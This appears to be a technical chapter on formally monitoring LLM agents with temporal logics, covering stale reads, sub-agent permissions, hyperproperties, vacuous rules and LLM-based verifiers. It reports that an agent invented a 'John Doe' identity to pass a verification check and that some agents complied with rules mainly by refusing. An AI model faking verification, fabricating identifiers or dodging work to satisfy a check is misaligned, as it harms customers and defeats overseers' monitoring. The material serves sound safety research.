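A correct check can be out of date by the time the agent acts. In the TLA specification of the refund agent, the action Refund tests paidBy[x] = m and records the refund in a single step. A real agent reads the payment method, generates text for several seconds and then calls the refund tool. Other agents can act between the read and the call.

Khan names the basic failure *stale generation*: an agent reads a value, another agent changes it while the first is still generating, and the first then commits a result based on the old value. Forbidding it takes a formula with the shape of C1:

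G(commit → (¬overwrite S read))

Here *read* replaces *login*, and *overwrite*, a change by another agent, replaces *logout*. Khan also requires the new value to differ from the old one. In 300 sessions with GPT-4o, the failure rate was 1%, 35% or 100%, depending on the workload. Khan designed the 1% and 100% workloads to produce those results, so the figures do not measure how common the problem is in practice.

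Researchers disagree about whether misalignment between agents is a shared-data problem. *Position* (2026), a position paper on multi-agent systems, cites an audit that attributed 36.9% of failures to such misalignment, and interprets these failures as stale reads and inconsistent state. Khan instead treats misalignment as a failure of reasoning and coordination, and argues that existing benchmarks rarely make agents compete for shared data. Such conflicts do occur, and Khan reproduced one in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, where one update silently overwrote another.

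The formula above is often too strict as a constraint. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares three guards, which are conditions that a PostgreSQL database can check at the moment of a write. The study tested 16 infrastructure operations, such as restarting a job or granting a role, while a competing writer changed the data. In 1,600 trials per guard, the competing change was harmless, such as a new entry in an audit field.

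| The write goes ahead only if | Harmless changes that blocked it | Safe completions, all trials |
|---|---|---|
| nothing in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| the record's version has not changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| the operation's safety condition still holds | 0% | 74.4% |

The last column also includes trials in which the competing writer produced the right result. None of the three guards let through an unsafe write under the conditions they were built for. Checking first and writing separately produced 45.5% unsafe writes when the competing change always came between the check and the write, which was no better than not checking. The safety condition protects only against the hazards it includes, and all five that the researchers left out got through.

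The version check also has to use a version number stored by the software, not one supplied by the model. When the number came from the model's proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. Phi-4-mini wrote a version other than the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals, and a wrong guess sometimes matched the record's new version. The Qwen and Gemma models copied the number faithfully and had rates of at most 1.1%. When the software stored the number, there were no unsafe writes. All of these models were small.

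The same technique can enforce the stricter version of C5. If the shop stores the latest fraud result in the same database record as the refund, one statement can mark the refund as paid only if that result is still "cleared", regardless of what the payer knows. The transaction still doesn't cover the payment itself, which the bank carries out separately.

A condition on one record is not enough when a task depends on many objects. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example recorded on a live cluster of servers. Agent A had to find and repair every service running a faulty software image. Agent B had to create a *canary*, a trial copy of one service, with the same image as the original. A listed the services before the canary existed, and B read the original's image before A repaired that service. Both agents reported success, but the canary was left with the faulty image.

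If either agent had finished before the other started, the canary would have had the right image. *Serialisability* requires the outcome of a parallel run to match the outcome of running the agents one at a time in some order. A sufficient test on a recorded run draws an arrow from one agent to another whenever the first read or wrote an object before the second did and at least one of the two was writing. If the arrows form no cycle, the run is serialisable. Here A did its listing before B created the canary, and B read the image before A made its repair, so the arrows form a cycle. An engineer could instead write the constraint "the canary has the same image as the live service", but would have to think of it beforehand.

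Enforcing serialisability can cancel the benefit of running agents in parallel. Lyu and colleagues compared several methods on ten workloads in which agents competed for the same objects:

| Method | Speed relative to one agent at a time | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | faster | 13% of trials passed |
| Locking objects until the task ends | 1.04× | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Checking for conflicts at the end and starting again | 0.93× | 0.95 restarts per trial, 1.83× the tokens |
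| CoAgent | 1.4× | correctness within 5% of running one at a time, 1.15× the tokens |

CoAgent notifies an agent when another agent changes something the first has read. The LLM then decides whether its plan is affected and repairs only the affected steps. The guarantee therefore depends on the LLM's judgement, and DeepSeek V4 Flash misjudged whether a notification was relevant in 5% of trials. Khan found a lower overhead for conflict checking, with about 8% more tokens on one workload and no measurable increase on the others, while locking cost up to 1.6 times as much with GPT-4o and 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two studies probably differ because their agents collided at different rates and lost different amounts of work at each restart.

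## How can a constraint cover forks, sub-agents and several runs?

A fork is the point where an agent starts copies of itself, or sub-agents, that continue separately. A run with forks forms a tree, as the possible futures in CTL do. At most one of those futures will happen, but every branch of the run is executed, so a log can record the whole tree.

In this invented run, a customer complains that order B2 arrived late. The agent forks into two copies, each of which should search some records and then write a report. Copy 1 has finished and copy 2 is still working:

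| Node | Agent | Event | Next nodes | EF refund | AF report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | parent | fork | 1, 2 | true | undecided |
| 1 | copy 1 | search | 3 | false | true |
| 2 | copy 2 | search | 4 | true | undecided |
| 3 | copy 1 | report | none | false | true |
| 4 | copy 2 | refund | none yet | true | undecided |

On this tree, E means "on some branch" and A means "on every branch". Once all the copies have finished, a program can label the nodes in one pass from the leaves to the root. CTL is defined over infinite paths, so Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner (2021), in *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties*, add a step from the last state of each recorded run back to itself.

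Some labels become final while the tree is still growing. EF refund is true at the root as soon as one copy pays a refund. AF report becomes false there if copy 2 finishes without a report, and true once copy 2 writes one. This assumes that new branches start only where a copy is working. If an engineer can start another copy from a saved checkpoint, a branch without a report may still appear below node 1, so a true label for AF report cannot be final until nobody can add branches.

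A formula can also mean something different on an observed tree. AG EF stop, the formula for C4, is true of a finished tree exactly when every branch ends in a state where the agent has stopped. Its truth is therefore not evidence that anyone could have stopped the copies earlier.

Suppose both copies refund B2 and their branches are otherwise identical. The tree is then bisimilar to one with a single copy, so no formula of CTL, CTL\* or the mu-calculus can forbid the double payment without also forbidding a single one. This is harmless when the branches are possible futures, because only one of them will happen, but when they are copies the customer gets the money twice. The log therefore has to record which copy made each call.

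Each path from the root to a leaf is an ordinary trace that includes the parent's history, so a copy inherits any login from before the fork. But if copy 1 logs the user out, the logout is not on copy 2's branch, so checking C1 branch by branch would let copy 2 keep reading the account. C1 must instead be checked against a merged log, or against the causal order of events if one copy learns through messages what the other has done.

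### Matching results to requests

Most sub-agents return a result to the agent that started them. In a flat trace, it may be unclear which request a result answers. Here a parent agent starts a fraud checker, which starts a third agent to look up the card:

| Position | Event | Kind | Next for the same agent | Caller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | parent reads order B2 | internal | 1 | none |
| 1 | parent starts checker | call | 6 | none |
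| 2 | checker starts card agent | call | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | card agent queries the bank | internal | none | 2 |
| 4 | card agent returns "failed" | return | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | checker reads the customer's history | internal | none | 1 |
| 6 | checker returns "cleared" | return | 7 | none |
| 7 | parent refunds B2 | internal | none | none |

The next return after the parent's request is "failed", but that return answers the checker's request. An LTL formula can find the return that answers the parent's request if the nesting has a known maximum depth, but not if the depth is unlimited, for the same reason that a finite automaton cannot compare the number of refunds with the number of purchases.

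A trace with matched calls and returns is a *nested word*. Alur, Etessami and Madhusudan (2004), in *A Temporal Logic of Nested Calls and Returns*, introduced the logic CaRet for such traces. It keeps the operators of LTL and adds two further versions of "next" and "until":

- *Abstract next*, written Xᵃ, jumps from a call to its matching return. From any other position it goes to the following one, unless that is a return, in which case there is no abstract next position.
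- *Caller*, written X⁻, goes back to the most recent call that has not yet returned.
- Uᵃ and U⁻ are the "until" operators along the paths that these steps produce.

At position 1, Xᵃ cleared is true because the matching return is at position 6. CaRet can also state what a sub-agent must achieve. If p holds when the agent calls a checker, then q must hold when the checker returns:

G(call ∧ checker ∧ p → Xᵃ q)

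This formula fails if the checker never returns. Replacing Xᵃ q with ¬Xᵃ ¬q gives a weaker rule that constrains only checkers that return.

### A sub-agent's permissions

C6 says that a sub-agent never holds a permission that its parent lacks. For each permission p, let holdsₚ mean that the agent acting at the current position holds p. In CaRet, C6 becomes:

G(holdsₚ → ¬X⁻ ¬holdsₚ)

So an agent that holds p must either have no caller or have a caller that held p when making the call. The formula also applies at the call, so if the card agent holds p, the checker and the parent must have held it too.

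Alur, Etessami and Madhusudan describe a related check on permissions called *stack inspection*. The formula G(useₚ → G⁻ holdsₚ) requires that whenever an agent uses permission p, every agent in its chain of callers has p. In CaRet, such checks can also depend on history, for example so that an agent loses one permission after using another.

The CaRet version of C6 has two weaknesses. It checks the parent's permissions only at the moment of the call, so it does not detect if an administrator revokes one while the sub-agent is working. It also works only if calls nest, with the most recent call returning first. Suppose the parent starts one checker for order A1 and then, without waiting, another for B2. If the result for A1 arrives first, the matching rule pairs it with the most recent call, which was for B2.

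Agent identifiers avoid both problems. In first-order temporal logic, C6 is

G ∀a ∀b ∀p (O start(a, b) ∧ holds(b, p) → holds(a, p))

where start(a, b) means that agent a starts agent b, and holds(b, p) means that b currently has permission p. The variables range over all possible identifiers, so the formula covers agents created during the run. A monitor like Basin and colleagues' adds a row to its table for each new pair of parent and child, and checks the current permissions of both.

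The shop still has to decide what should happen when a parent ends before its child. If the parent loses its permissions when it ends, the formula requires the child to lose them too. This case does not arise in CaRet, because a parent waits for its sub-agent to return.

| | CaRet | Identifiers in first-order temporal logic |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's permissions | at the call | at every moment |
| Sub-agents that run in parallel | results may go to the wrong request | supported |
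| Chains of ancestors of any length | supported | only if the log lists each agent's ancestors |
| Model checking | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable if the data has no limit |

CaRet model checking uses *recursive state machines*, in which each kind of agent is a finite graph that can call any kind, including its own. At each call, the algorithm stores the subformulas that are true there on a stack. At the matching return, it removes them and checks that the return satisfies what they require of it. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the machine and exponential in the length of the formula, the same as for LTL on these machines.

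Some rules about sub-agents are hard to state in CaRet. A rule confined to one sub-agent and its descendants needs an operator that moves only downwards through the calls, and according to *POTL* (2019), CaRet has none. A "within" operator, which evaluates a formula on the part of the trace between a call and its return, addresses this but raises the complexity of model checking to 2EXPTIME. *Visibly Linear Temporal Logic*, by Bozzelli and Sánchez, gives a logic that is more expressive than CaRet and has the same complexity as CaRet. *A Fixpoint Calculus for Local and Global Program Flows*, by Alur, Chaudhuri and Madhusudan, combines nested calls with possible futures by extending the mu-calculus to trees where calls and returns are visible.

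### Comparing two runs

Suppose the shop's agent offers discounts and must make the same offer to two customers who differ only in a protected attribute, such as religion. If one session ends with a 10% discount and the other with 5%, neither session shows a violation on its own.

No LTL formula can express this constraint, because an LTL formula is true or false of each run separately. Either session would be acceptable as the system's only run, but a system that can produce both violates the constraint.

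The constraint is a *hyperproperty*, a property of a set of traces. CTL\* cannot express it either, even though it can quantify over paths twice. In A A φ, the second quantifier picks a new path and φ can no longer refer to the first. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, solved this by naming the traces. Their logic HyperLTL has the grammar

ψ ::= ∃π ψ | ∀π ψ | φ

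φ ::= a_π | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | X φ | φ U φ

where π is a variable for a trace and a_π means that atom a is true on trace π. The quantifiers range over the system's traces. The temporal operators advance all the chosen traces together, one position at a time.

The discount rule becomes:

∀π ∀π′ (case_π = case_π′ → G(closed_π ∧ closed_π′ → offer_π = offer_π′))

Here *case* is all the information the shop has about the customer at position 0 except the protected attribute, and "=" means all the relevant atoms agree. The formula compares offers only after both sessions have closed, assuming that *closed* stays true and *offer* keeps its final value. Comparing offers at every position would penalise an agent for making one more lookup in one session than in the other.

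Security researchers call a closely related policy *observational determinism*. It requires runs with the same public inputs to have the same public outputs, whatever the secret inputs are. The protected attribute corresponds to the secret input. Some policies relate more than two runs. For example, limiting a deterministic program's leak to n bits means that among any 2ⁿ + 1 runs with the same public inputs, at least two must have the same public outputs.

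The formula is stricter than the sentence it came from. It also compares customers with the same attribute, so an LLM that samples its answers and sometimes offers the same customer 5% and sometimes 10% violates it. A weaker version allows for randomness:

∀π ∃π′ (case_π = case_π′ ∧ attribute_π ≠ attribute_π′ ∧ F(closed_π ∧ closed_π′ ∧ offer_π = offer_π′))

The formula requires that for every run there is another in which a customer with a different attribute gets the same offer. This is probably too weak, because the formula can be true even if one group gets the 10% offer in nine sessions out of ten and the other gets it in one out of a hundred. Both offers are still possible for both groups. HyperLTL cannot express probabilities, which Clarkson and colleagues left to future work.

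HyperCTL\* allows quantifiers anywhere in the formula:

φ ::= a_π | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | X φ | φ U φ | ∃π φ

A new path starts at the current state of the path quantified most recently. The formula can therefore compare runs that share a past and then separate, as copies do after a fork:

∀π G(ready_π → ∀π′ G(offer_π = offer_π′))

This means that once the agent is ready to make an offer, all its possible futures contain the same offers. HyperLTL formulas quantify over traces only at the start and cannot refer to the state where the traces separate. Clarkson and colleagues give ∀π X ∀π′ X (a_π ↔ a_π′) as a formula with no HyperLTL equivalent. HyperLTL also cannot express C4, because two systems with the same traces can differ in whether they satisfy it. HyperCTL\* can express C4 because it contains CTL\*.

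### Which verdicts several runs allow

Two runs are enough to refute the strict discount rule. Bonakdarpour encountered a real violation of a similar rule in the conference software EDAS, where authors were not supposed to know the decisions on pending papers. The "Session" column said "not yet assigned" for one pending paper, as it did for accepted papers, and was empty for another, as it was for rejected ones. Comparing the two rows revealed both decisions.

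The next session may conflict with an old one, so a monitor can never confirm the strict rule and must keep a record of past sessions. Monitors for hyperproperties in general store whole traces, but the discount rule needs only a table of cases and offers.

A monitor can never reach a final verdict on the weaker rule. If a customer got 10% and no matching session exists, the monitor cannot report a violation, because a matching session may take place next week. If every session so far has a match, it cannot report satisfaction, because the next session may not have one. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties (Extended Version)* (2019) proves that this problem affects a large class of formulas of the form ∀π ∃π′ G F, where F compares the current states of the two traces. The theorem applies to black-box systems, for which any further observation is possible. If the monitor has information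 about which traces the system can produce, it can sometimes reach a verdict.

In *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025), a program constructs the second trace, so the monitor does not have to wait for the system to produce it. For the shop, this program could compute the offer that a customer with a different attribute should get under the official price list. The monitor could then detect a mismatch after one session, though its verdict would depend on the price list being right.

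### The cost of comparing runs

Evaluating either rule on a finished set of logs is easy. What makes HyperLTL expensive is checking all the runs of a system with loops, especially if the quantifiers alternate between ∀ and ∃. Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner give these results for a fixed formula, as the system or the log grows:

| Quantifiers | Tree of recorded runs | Graph with loops only at the ends | Any transition system |
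|---|---|---|---|
| ∀ only or ∃ only | L-complete | NL-complete | NL-complete |
| One alternation | L-complete | NP-complete or co-NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| k alternations, k ≥ 2 | L-complete | between NP and PSPACE | (k − 1)-EXPSPACE-complete |
| No limit on alternations | L-complete | PSPACE-complete | non-elementary |

*L* means that memory grows with the logarithm of the input's length, which is enough to track a fixed number of positions in the log. *NL* is the same for programs that may guess. Both classes lie within P. In (k − 1)-EXPSPACE, memory can grow as a tower of k − 1 exponentials, and "non-elementary" means that no tower of fixed height is enough.

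If the formula can grow too, model checking on a general system is PSPACE-complete without quantifier alternation, as it is for LTL, and each alternation adds an exponential to the complexity. HyperCTL\* model checking is also decidable, but its complexity is non-elementary. HyperCTL\* satisfiability is undecidable, so no program can determine for every set of such rules whether they contradict each other.

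Clarkson and colleagues' prototype handled systems of up to ten states in about ten seconds. According to *OmegaHyper* (2026), AutoHyper was the only complete model checker for every HyperLTL formula on every finite-state system. Even for a formula with one quantifier alternation, AutoHyper has to combine several copies of the system and complement an automaton built from them. Other tools handle larger systems by searching runs only up to a maximum length.

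### Running the same system again

Several runs can also refute a branching-time constraint that one run cannot. Suppose that after looking up an order, the agent must not be able both to pay a refund and to edit the payment method:

[lookup]([refund] false ∨ [edit] false)

The formula is about what the agent *can* do after the lookup, but one run shows at most one of the two actions. *If At First You Don't Succeed* (Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb, 2023) studies monitors that collect traces from several runs of the same system, all starting from the same state. Here the useful traces are *lookup, refund* and *lookup, edit*.

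Even these two traces may not prove a violation. An agent that gets only one of the two tools, chosen at random during each lookup, can produce both traces and still satisfy the constraint. So the monitor can combine the traces only if *lookup* is *deterministic*, meaning that it always leads from the same state to equivalent states. If the shop assigns the tool before the lookup and logs the assignment, the traces differ from that event on and the monitor does not combine them.

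From a single run, a monitor can always detect violations only of branching-time formulas built from "true", "false", "and", [a] and max X. Achilleos and colleagues proved that with repeated runs the formulas can also contain "or", provided that every action leading up to it is deterministic. If the system's internal actions are deterministic too, these formulas and their equivalents are the only ones whose violations a monitor can always detect from repeated runs.

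Repeated runs can neither confirm nor refute C4. Even if a thousand runs contain no stop, they do not show that stopping is impossible, because a system with one extra transition to a stopped state could have produced the same runs.

To detect a violation, the monitor needs at least one additional trace for each "or" it has to refute, if the alternatives concern different actions. The number of "or"s does not set a maximum. For one recursive formula with a single "or", Achilleos and colleagues give violating systems that need two, three and four traces. The monitor also cannot steer the system, so the shop may run the agent many times without seeing the second action.

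The results apply to systems of *actors*, which send each other messages and can start new actors while running. In one example, a server delegates work to two helpers. One requests more memory and the other closes a connection. The server should never be able to do both. If the log shows the helpers' identifiers, two runs are enough to prove a violation. If the identifiers are hidden, the monitor cannot determine whether the server was in an equivalent state both times, so it gives no verdict. Anyone who wants to compare runs should therefore log messages between sub-agents as well as tool calls.

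Two runs of an LLM agent start from the same state only if the model, the prompt, any saved memory and the shop's database are all the same, so a refund in the first run has to be undone before the second. Text the model writes before the lookup is also part of its state, and sampling can make that text differ between runs.

Forking the agent from a snapshot taken just after the lookup avoids most of this. Each copy then has the same text in its context and, if it gets its own copy of the database, the same data. If one copy pays a refund and another edits the payment method, the state in the snapshot allowed both actions, and the monitor does not depend on lookups being deterministic. Achilleos and colleagues mention earlier work by Abramsky on tests that can copy a system at any point in a run.

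## Does the formula say what was meant?

A monitor can evaluate C1 correctly at every event and still let through a run that the shop wanted to stop. Correctness proofs for monitors, including those checked in Isabelle/HOL and Lean, show only that a program's verdicts match a formula. The formula itself fails to express what the shop meant if an atom is true when the corresponding fact is false, if the rule's trigger never occurs, or if the formula has a different scope from the words it came from.

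### An atom that is true for the wrong reason

In the shop's log, *login* is true when `find_user` finds a user. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) describes a run in which an agent exploited this kind of definition. A τ-bench customer who wanted to change a delivery address was reluctant to share personal details and asked for another way to verify their identity. The agent, running on GPT-OSS-20B, looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The lookup succeeded, and the agent completed the task with a full score.

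As a trace of atoms, this run is a login followed by an access, so it satisfies C1 even though nobody had verified the customer. An honest session can produce the same trace, so no other formula over the same atoms could distinguish the two. The atom has to change, for example by also requiring that the name and postcode appeared in an earlier message from the customer. Sah and colleagues propose a gate that accepts an identifier only if an earlier tool call returned it. Taken literally, this would reject an email address the customer had just typed, so for C1 the gate has to search the customer's messages as well. It would still accept somebody else's address if the customer typed it.

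Few existing systems cover this problem. Dantas and colleagues compared seven verification and enforcement systems by the kinds of property they address. Six do not check whether the credentials an agent supplies are genuine, and the seventh, Agent-C, checks this only partially.

### A rule that nothing triggers

"p implies q" means "not p, or q", so C3 for a single ticket, G(open → F close), holds on every run where *open* is never true. If an engineer renames the tool `open_ticket` to `create_ticket` and forgets to update the atom *open*, every later session satisfies C3, however many tickets stay open. The formula is then *vacuously* satisfied, meaning that the part after the arrow makes no difference to the verdict.

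A simple test for vacuous satisfaction is to replace the part after the arrow with "false" and evaluate the formula again. C3 becomes G(open → false), which is equivalent to G ¬open. If a run also satisfies the new formula, it satisfied C3 only vacuously. For C1, the same replacement gives G ¬access.

A vacuous pass in one session is usually harmless, since many customers never need a ticket. But if 10,000 sessions in a row satisfy G ¬*open* in a shop that handles returns every day, the atom *open* is almost certainly broken. An engineer with a model of the system can also check before deployment whether any run reaches a state where *open* is true.

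An agent can also cause vacuous passes by avoiding the trigger, as in AgentLTL's tests, where models complied mainly by refusing to answer.

### From words to a formula

Suppose the shop's policy is that no ticket stays open forever, and a specifier writes G(open → F close), where *open* stands for the agent's own call. The formula expresses C3, but it is narrower than the policy because it does not cover tickets that customers open on the website.

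A translation can also add a duty that nobody intended. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, use a test rule that reads, informally, "Whenever a square appears, a fox should not appear until a circle appears." Their LTL version uses U, so it also requires a circle to appear eventually. The same choice in the logout part of C1 gives

G(logout → (¬access U login))

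A session in which the customer logs out and never logs back in violates this formula, because U requires a later login. With W instead of U, the session would satisfy the formula, because W does not require one.

LLMs can now write such formulas, and they make similar mistakes. The most cited figures come from a related task. In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) asked models to translate descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a language for describing a problem's initial state and goal to a planning program. Without examples or fine-tuning, GPT-4o produced files that could be parsed in 96.1% of cases and solved by a planner in 94.4%, but only 24.8% were correct. In about 70% of cases, a planner could find a plan, but for the wrong problem. The best result after fine-tuning was 34.2%, from Gemma 2 27B.

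The researchers judged correctness by turning each file into a graph of objects and facts, adding the facts that the goal implied, and testing whether the result matched the reference solution's graph. This test is much stricter than checking whether the file runs: 94.4% of files ran, but only 24.8% matched. That gap is the most useful finding for anyone who tests a generated specification by trying it out.

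The two accuracy figures are weaker evidence about C1. Both models date from 2024, and the files described initial states and goals, with no constraints on what happens in between. Many errors also occurred because the models added object types that the planning domain did not have. Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored these types.

Dantas and colleagues found that LLMs write syntactically valid temporal logic formulas more than 90% of the time, but getting the meaning right is harder. Asking the user about ambiguous wording and breaking a requirement into smaller parts both help, but no study in their review reported a semantic error rate below 10% for open-ended tasks. Newer models still make semantic errors. One of the rules Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for Agent-C lost the link between the customer's identity and the profile being read.

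Correct temporal operators are also not enough to capture a rule. *GinSign* (2025) points out that a formula can be tested only once its atoms are linked to conditions on the system's states. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) introduces VLTL-Bench, a benchmark that includes baseline methods for this linking step. A translator could produce the right formula for C1 and still get the rule wrong by linking *login* to every lookup, including those that find nobody.

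### Atoms decided by a language model

Some atoms, such as "the customer agreed to the refund", are hard to test with ordinary code. Alamdari and colleagues use a *labelling function*, which takes the conversation so far and returns the atoms that are true now. An LLM can serve as this function. Their system, TRAC, passes the labels to a monitor that uses progression, so the LLM labels single events and the monitor tracks their order.

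TRAC's final verdicts are provably correct if the labels are perfect. The effect of a wrong label depends on the atom. For C1, a false *login* makes the monitor treat the account as open until the next logout, while a false *access* before any login causes an immediate and permanent "violated" verdict. Even at 99% accuracy, a run with 100 labels has a 63% chance of at least one mistake, assuming mistakes are independent. One version of TRAC therefore restarts the formula after each final verdict, so that a single false alarm does not end the monitoring.

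The researchers tested this version on logs of LLM agents in three simulated environments, where the agents delivered 20 packages by truck, cooked in a text game, or took measurements with a thermometer. The six labelling models were right 77–79% of the time on the truck logs and 98–99% on the thermometer logs. On the cooking logs, Qwen 2.5 7B reached 87% and the other five reached 98–99%.

TRAC was compared with LLM judges that read the whole log and the rules in English. Some judges also saw examples of violations and compliance, and some were given the true labels for every step. TRAC had the highest F₁ scores in every environment, and even with small labelling models it did better than the largest judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. The true labels did not reliably help the judges, so their main difficulty was apparently with the order of events.

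The reference verdicts came from the same monitor, given perfect labels. This is reasonable for comparing temporal reasoning, but it means the test could not detect a badly translated formula. If a formula differed from the English rule, a judge that followed the English would lose points. The researchers wrote the formulas by hand or compiled them from an existing planning language, so the test did not cover translation by an LLM.

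### How the judges' reasoning declines

To isolate temporal reasoning, Alamdari and colleagues generated artificial logs with lines such as "Step 5: Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer." Each event's properties were random, so a model could not predict what was likely to follow. Half the logs satisfied the rule, so guessing would score about 50%.

The simple rule was F(A ∧ X F B), meaning that A occurs and B occurs at some later step. The complex rule was a tree of alternatives with 16 possible sequences of events. The researchers made the task harder in three ways:

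| What they increased | Simple rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|
| Steps between A and B, from 1 to 1,000 | smaller models declined from about 10 steps, to near chance; the largest stayed accurate | the largest models declined too |
| Rules to check at once, from 1 to 20 | smaller models declined markedly | the largest models declined too |
| Objects described at each step | smaller models declined; the largest stayed accurate | the largest models declined too |

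A monitor with correct labels makes no such mistakes, because a gap of 1,000 steps doesn't change what it has to store. In a separate test with seven kinds of rule, neither using more precise English nor adding the LTL formula to the prompt reliably improved the judges' accuracy.

The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may well remain accurate over longer gaps. The judges also had no tools. An LLM that can write and run a short program could check F(A ∧ X F B) by searching the log for the two events, in effect writing its own monitor.

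### Intervening before a violation

Alamdari and colleagues also used TRAC to prevent violations. At each step, the monitor samples several possible continuations from the agent's model, evaluates the rules on each, and estimates the probability of a violation within the next three steps. Above a chosen threshold, it intervenes in one of three ways:

- *Resampling*: the model generates five outputs, and the monitor picks the one with the fewest predicted violations.
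- *Prompting*: the monitor adds to the prompt, in English, what the endangered rule still requires.
- *Switching*: a copy of the model that has been told only to obey the rules, and not to pursue the task, chooses the next action.

This method doesn't need the recorded runs that ProbGuard needs to learn its probabilities, but it has to call the model several times per step. The sampled continuations also contain no new input from the environment. For the shop, the monitor would predict the agent's next three actions without the replies from the tools or the customer.

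In 40 runs per method and environment, at least one of the three interventions reduced violations for every combination of model and environment, while task performance stayed roughly the same. This is encouraging, but it does not mean that each intervention worked everywhere, and a company would have to choose one before seeing the results.

### Blocked steps and completed tasks

The run with the invented "John Doe" comes from a study of how blocking unsafe actions with a verifier affects whole tasks. Sah and colleagues ran two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench in three setups, for 2,970 runs in total. In the simplest setup, the agent called the tools directly. The other two added a planner and a verifier, both using the same LLM as the agent, and one of them also included the company's policy in the verifier's prompt. When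 the verifier rejected an action, the agent could try again, but after three rejections in a turn its last proposal went through.

The headline result is that the verifier intercepted 94.1% of non-compliant proposals, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and without a violation. The table gives this share, with all correctly completed tasks in brackets:

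| Model and domain | No verifier | Verifier | Verifier with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% (22.7%) | 0.7% (25.3%) | 0.0% (23.3%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% (21.2%) | 0.0% (20.0%) | 0.6% (21.5%) |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% (28.7%) | 5.3% (26.0%) | 4.7% (25.3%) |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% (4.9%) | 4.4% (5.5%) | 2.9% (5.5%) |

The share of safe completions was already between 0 and 2.6% without a verifier, and no verifier lowered it, so blocking did not cause the low figures. These agents rarely finished a task, and when they did, they had usually broken a rule.

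The 94.1% interception rate applies only to GPT-OSS-20B in the retail domain, where an audit found invented or otherwise ungrounded identifiers in 93.7% of runs. The two figures are very unlikely to cover the same violations. At a 94.1% rate, the verifier would intercept about 16 violations for each one it missed. More than 600 runs with a verifier contained a bad identifier, so if these were the missed violations, there would have been around 10,000 interceptions. The whole study recorded only 2,414 series of rejections, nearly all of them a single rejection. The verifier apparently missed most of the invented identifiers, and the 94.1% excludes them. The audit may also have been too strict, because it counted any identifier not grounded in data retrieved from the shop's system. Read literally, this includes an email address that the customer typed.

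The agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens with the verifier, an increase the researchers call the "verifier tax". Rejections alone had a smaller effect on success than rejections combined with tool errors. Agents completed 21.3% of tasks in runs without rejections or tool errors, 18.7% in runs with only rejections, and 7.7% in runs with both.

The study therefore provides little evidence about formal monitors, since its verifier was an LLM with a prompt. It does show why constraints on steps and constraints on outcomes need separate checks. C1 constrains steps, while τ-bench's score depends on the final state of the database. The "John Doe" run reached the right final state through a forbidden step, whereas an agent that gives up after a rejection avoids the forbidden step but doesn't reach the right final state. A gate can block the forbidden step, but it can't give the agent the skill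 to finish the task another way. Stronger models seem to have more of that skill. With Agent-C on the same benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 followed every specified policy and completed slightly more tasks than without it.

### How certain is this evidence?

Dantas and colleagues call the verifier tax the most consequential single-study finding in their review, but they rate its certainty "Very Low", the lowest of four ratings. They use GRADE, a rating scheme that originated in medicine. Their version starts each claim at "High" and lowers it one level for each kind of weakness. They lowered this claim three levels because the study has limitations, its domain is narrow and the claim comes from a single study. "Very Low" means that further research is likely to produce substantially different figures. Seven of the nine main claims in the review have this rating, including the PDDL translation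 figures and the 100% conformance of runtime enforcement.

The low rating is appropriate, but the review misdescribes the result. Its ratings table lists the claim as "Enforcement reduces SSR", but the study's figures show no reduction in SSR, the share of tasks completed safely. The review also attributes the low SSR to agents finding other unsafe routes after a block. However, the agent that invented "John Doe" had no verifier, so nothing had blocked it.

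Only one person originally screened the studies for the review. When three of its authors repeated the search in September 2026, they retrieved only 13 of the 38 included studies, plus ten eligible ones that the first search should have found.

### The case for and against formulas

A formula has one correct verdict on a given trace of atoms, and anyone can recompute it. This matters in a dispute over whether an agent broke a rule, because an LLM judge may give a different verdict if run again. TRAC also records the events that changed what the rule still required, so a customer or regulator can see which step led to the verdict.

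Formulas also let specifiers find conflicts before anyone uses the rules. In an English manual, the conflict between the two rules about the next action after a refund may go unnoticed until an agent pays a refund. A solver finds it beforehand if the specifier adds F refund and has the solver check whether any run satisfies all three formulas. To choose between U and W, the specifier must also decide what should happen if the customer never logs in again.

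A wrong formula is dangerous because the monitor applies it consistently, giving the wrong verdict in every session. If an LLM supplies the labels, the verdicts are only as reproducible as those labels. Alamdari and colleagues warn that some vague requirements may be difficult to express in LTL, and that overconfidence in a monitor could lead companies to deploy unsafe systems. The choice of what to formalise also affects whose interests the monitor protects. For example, a shop might write careful rules about refunds but none about how long customers wait.

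Conformance scores measure agreement with the formula, so they cannot reveal these problems. A more informative test is to have people who know the policy, but have not seen the formula, judge a sample of recorded sessions. If they reject a session the monitor passed, an engineer can check whether the atoms were wrong, whether the rule was ever triggered, and whether the formula left out part of the policy.
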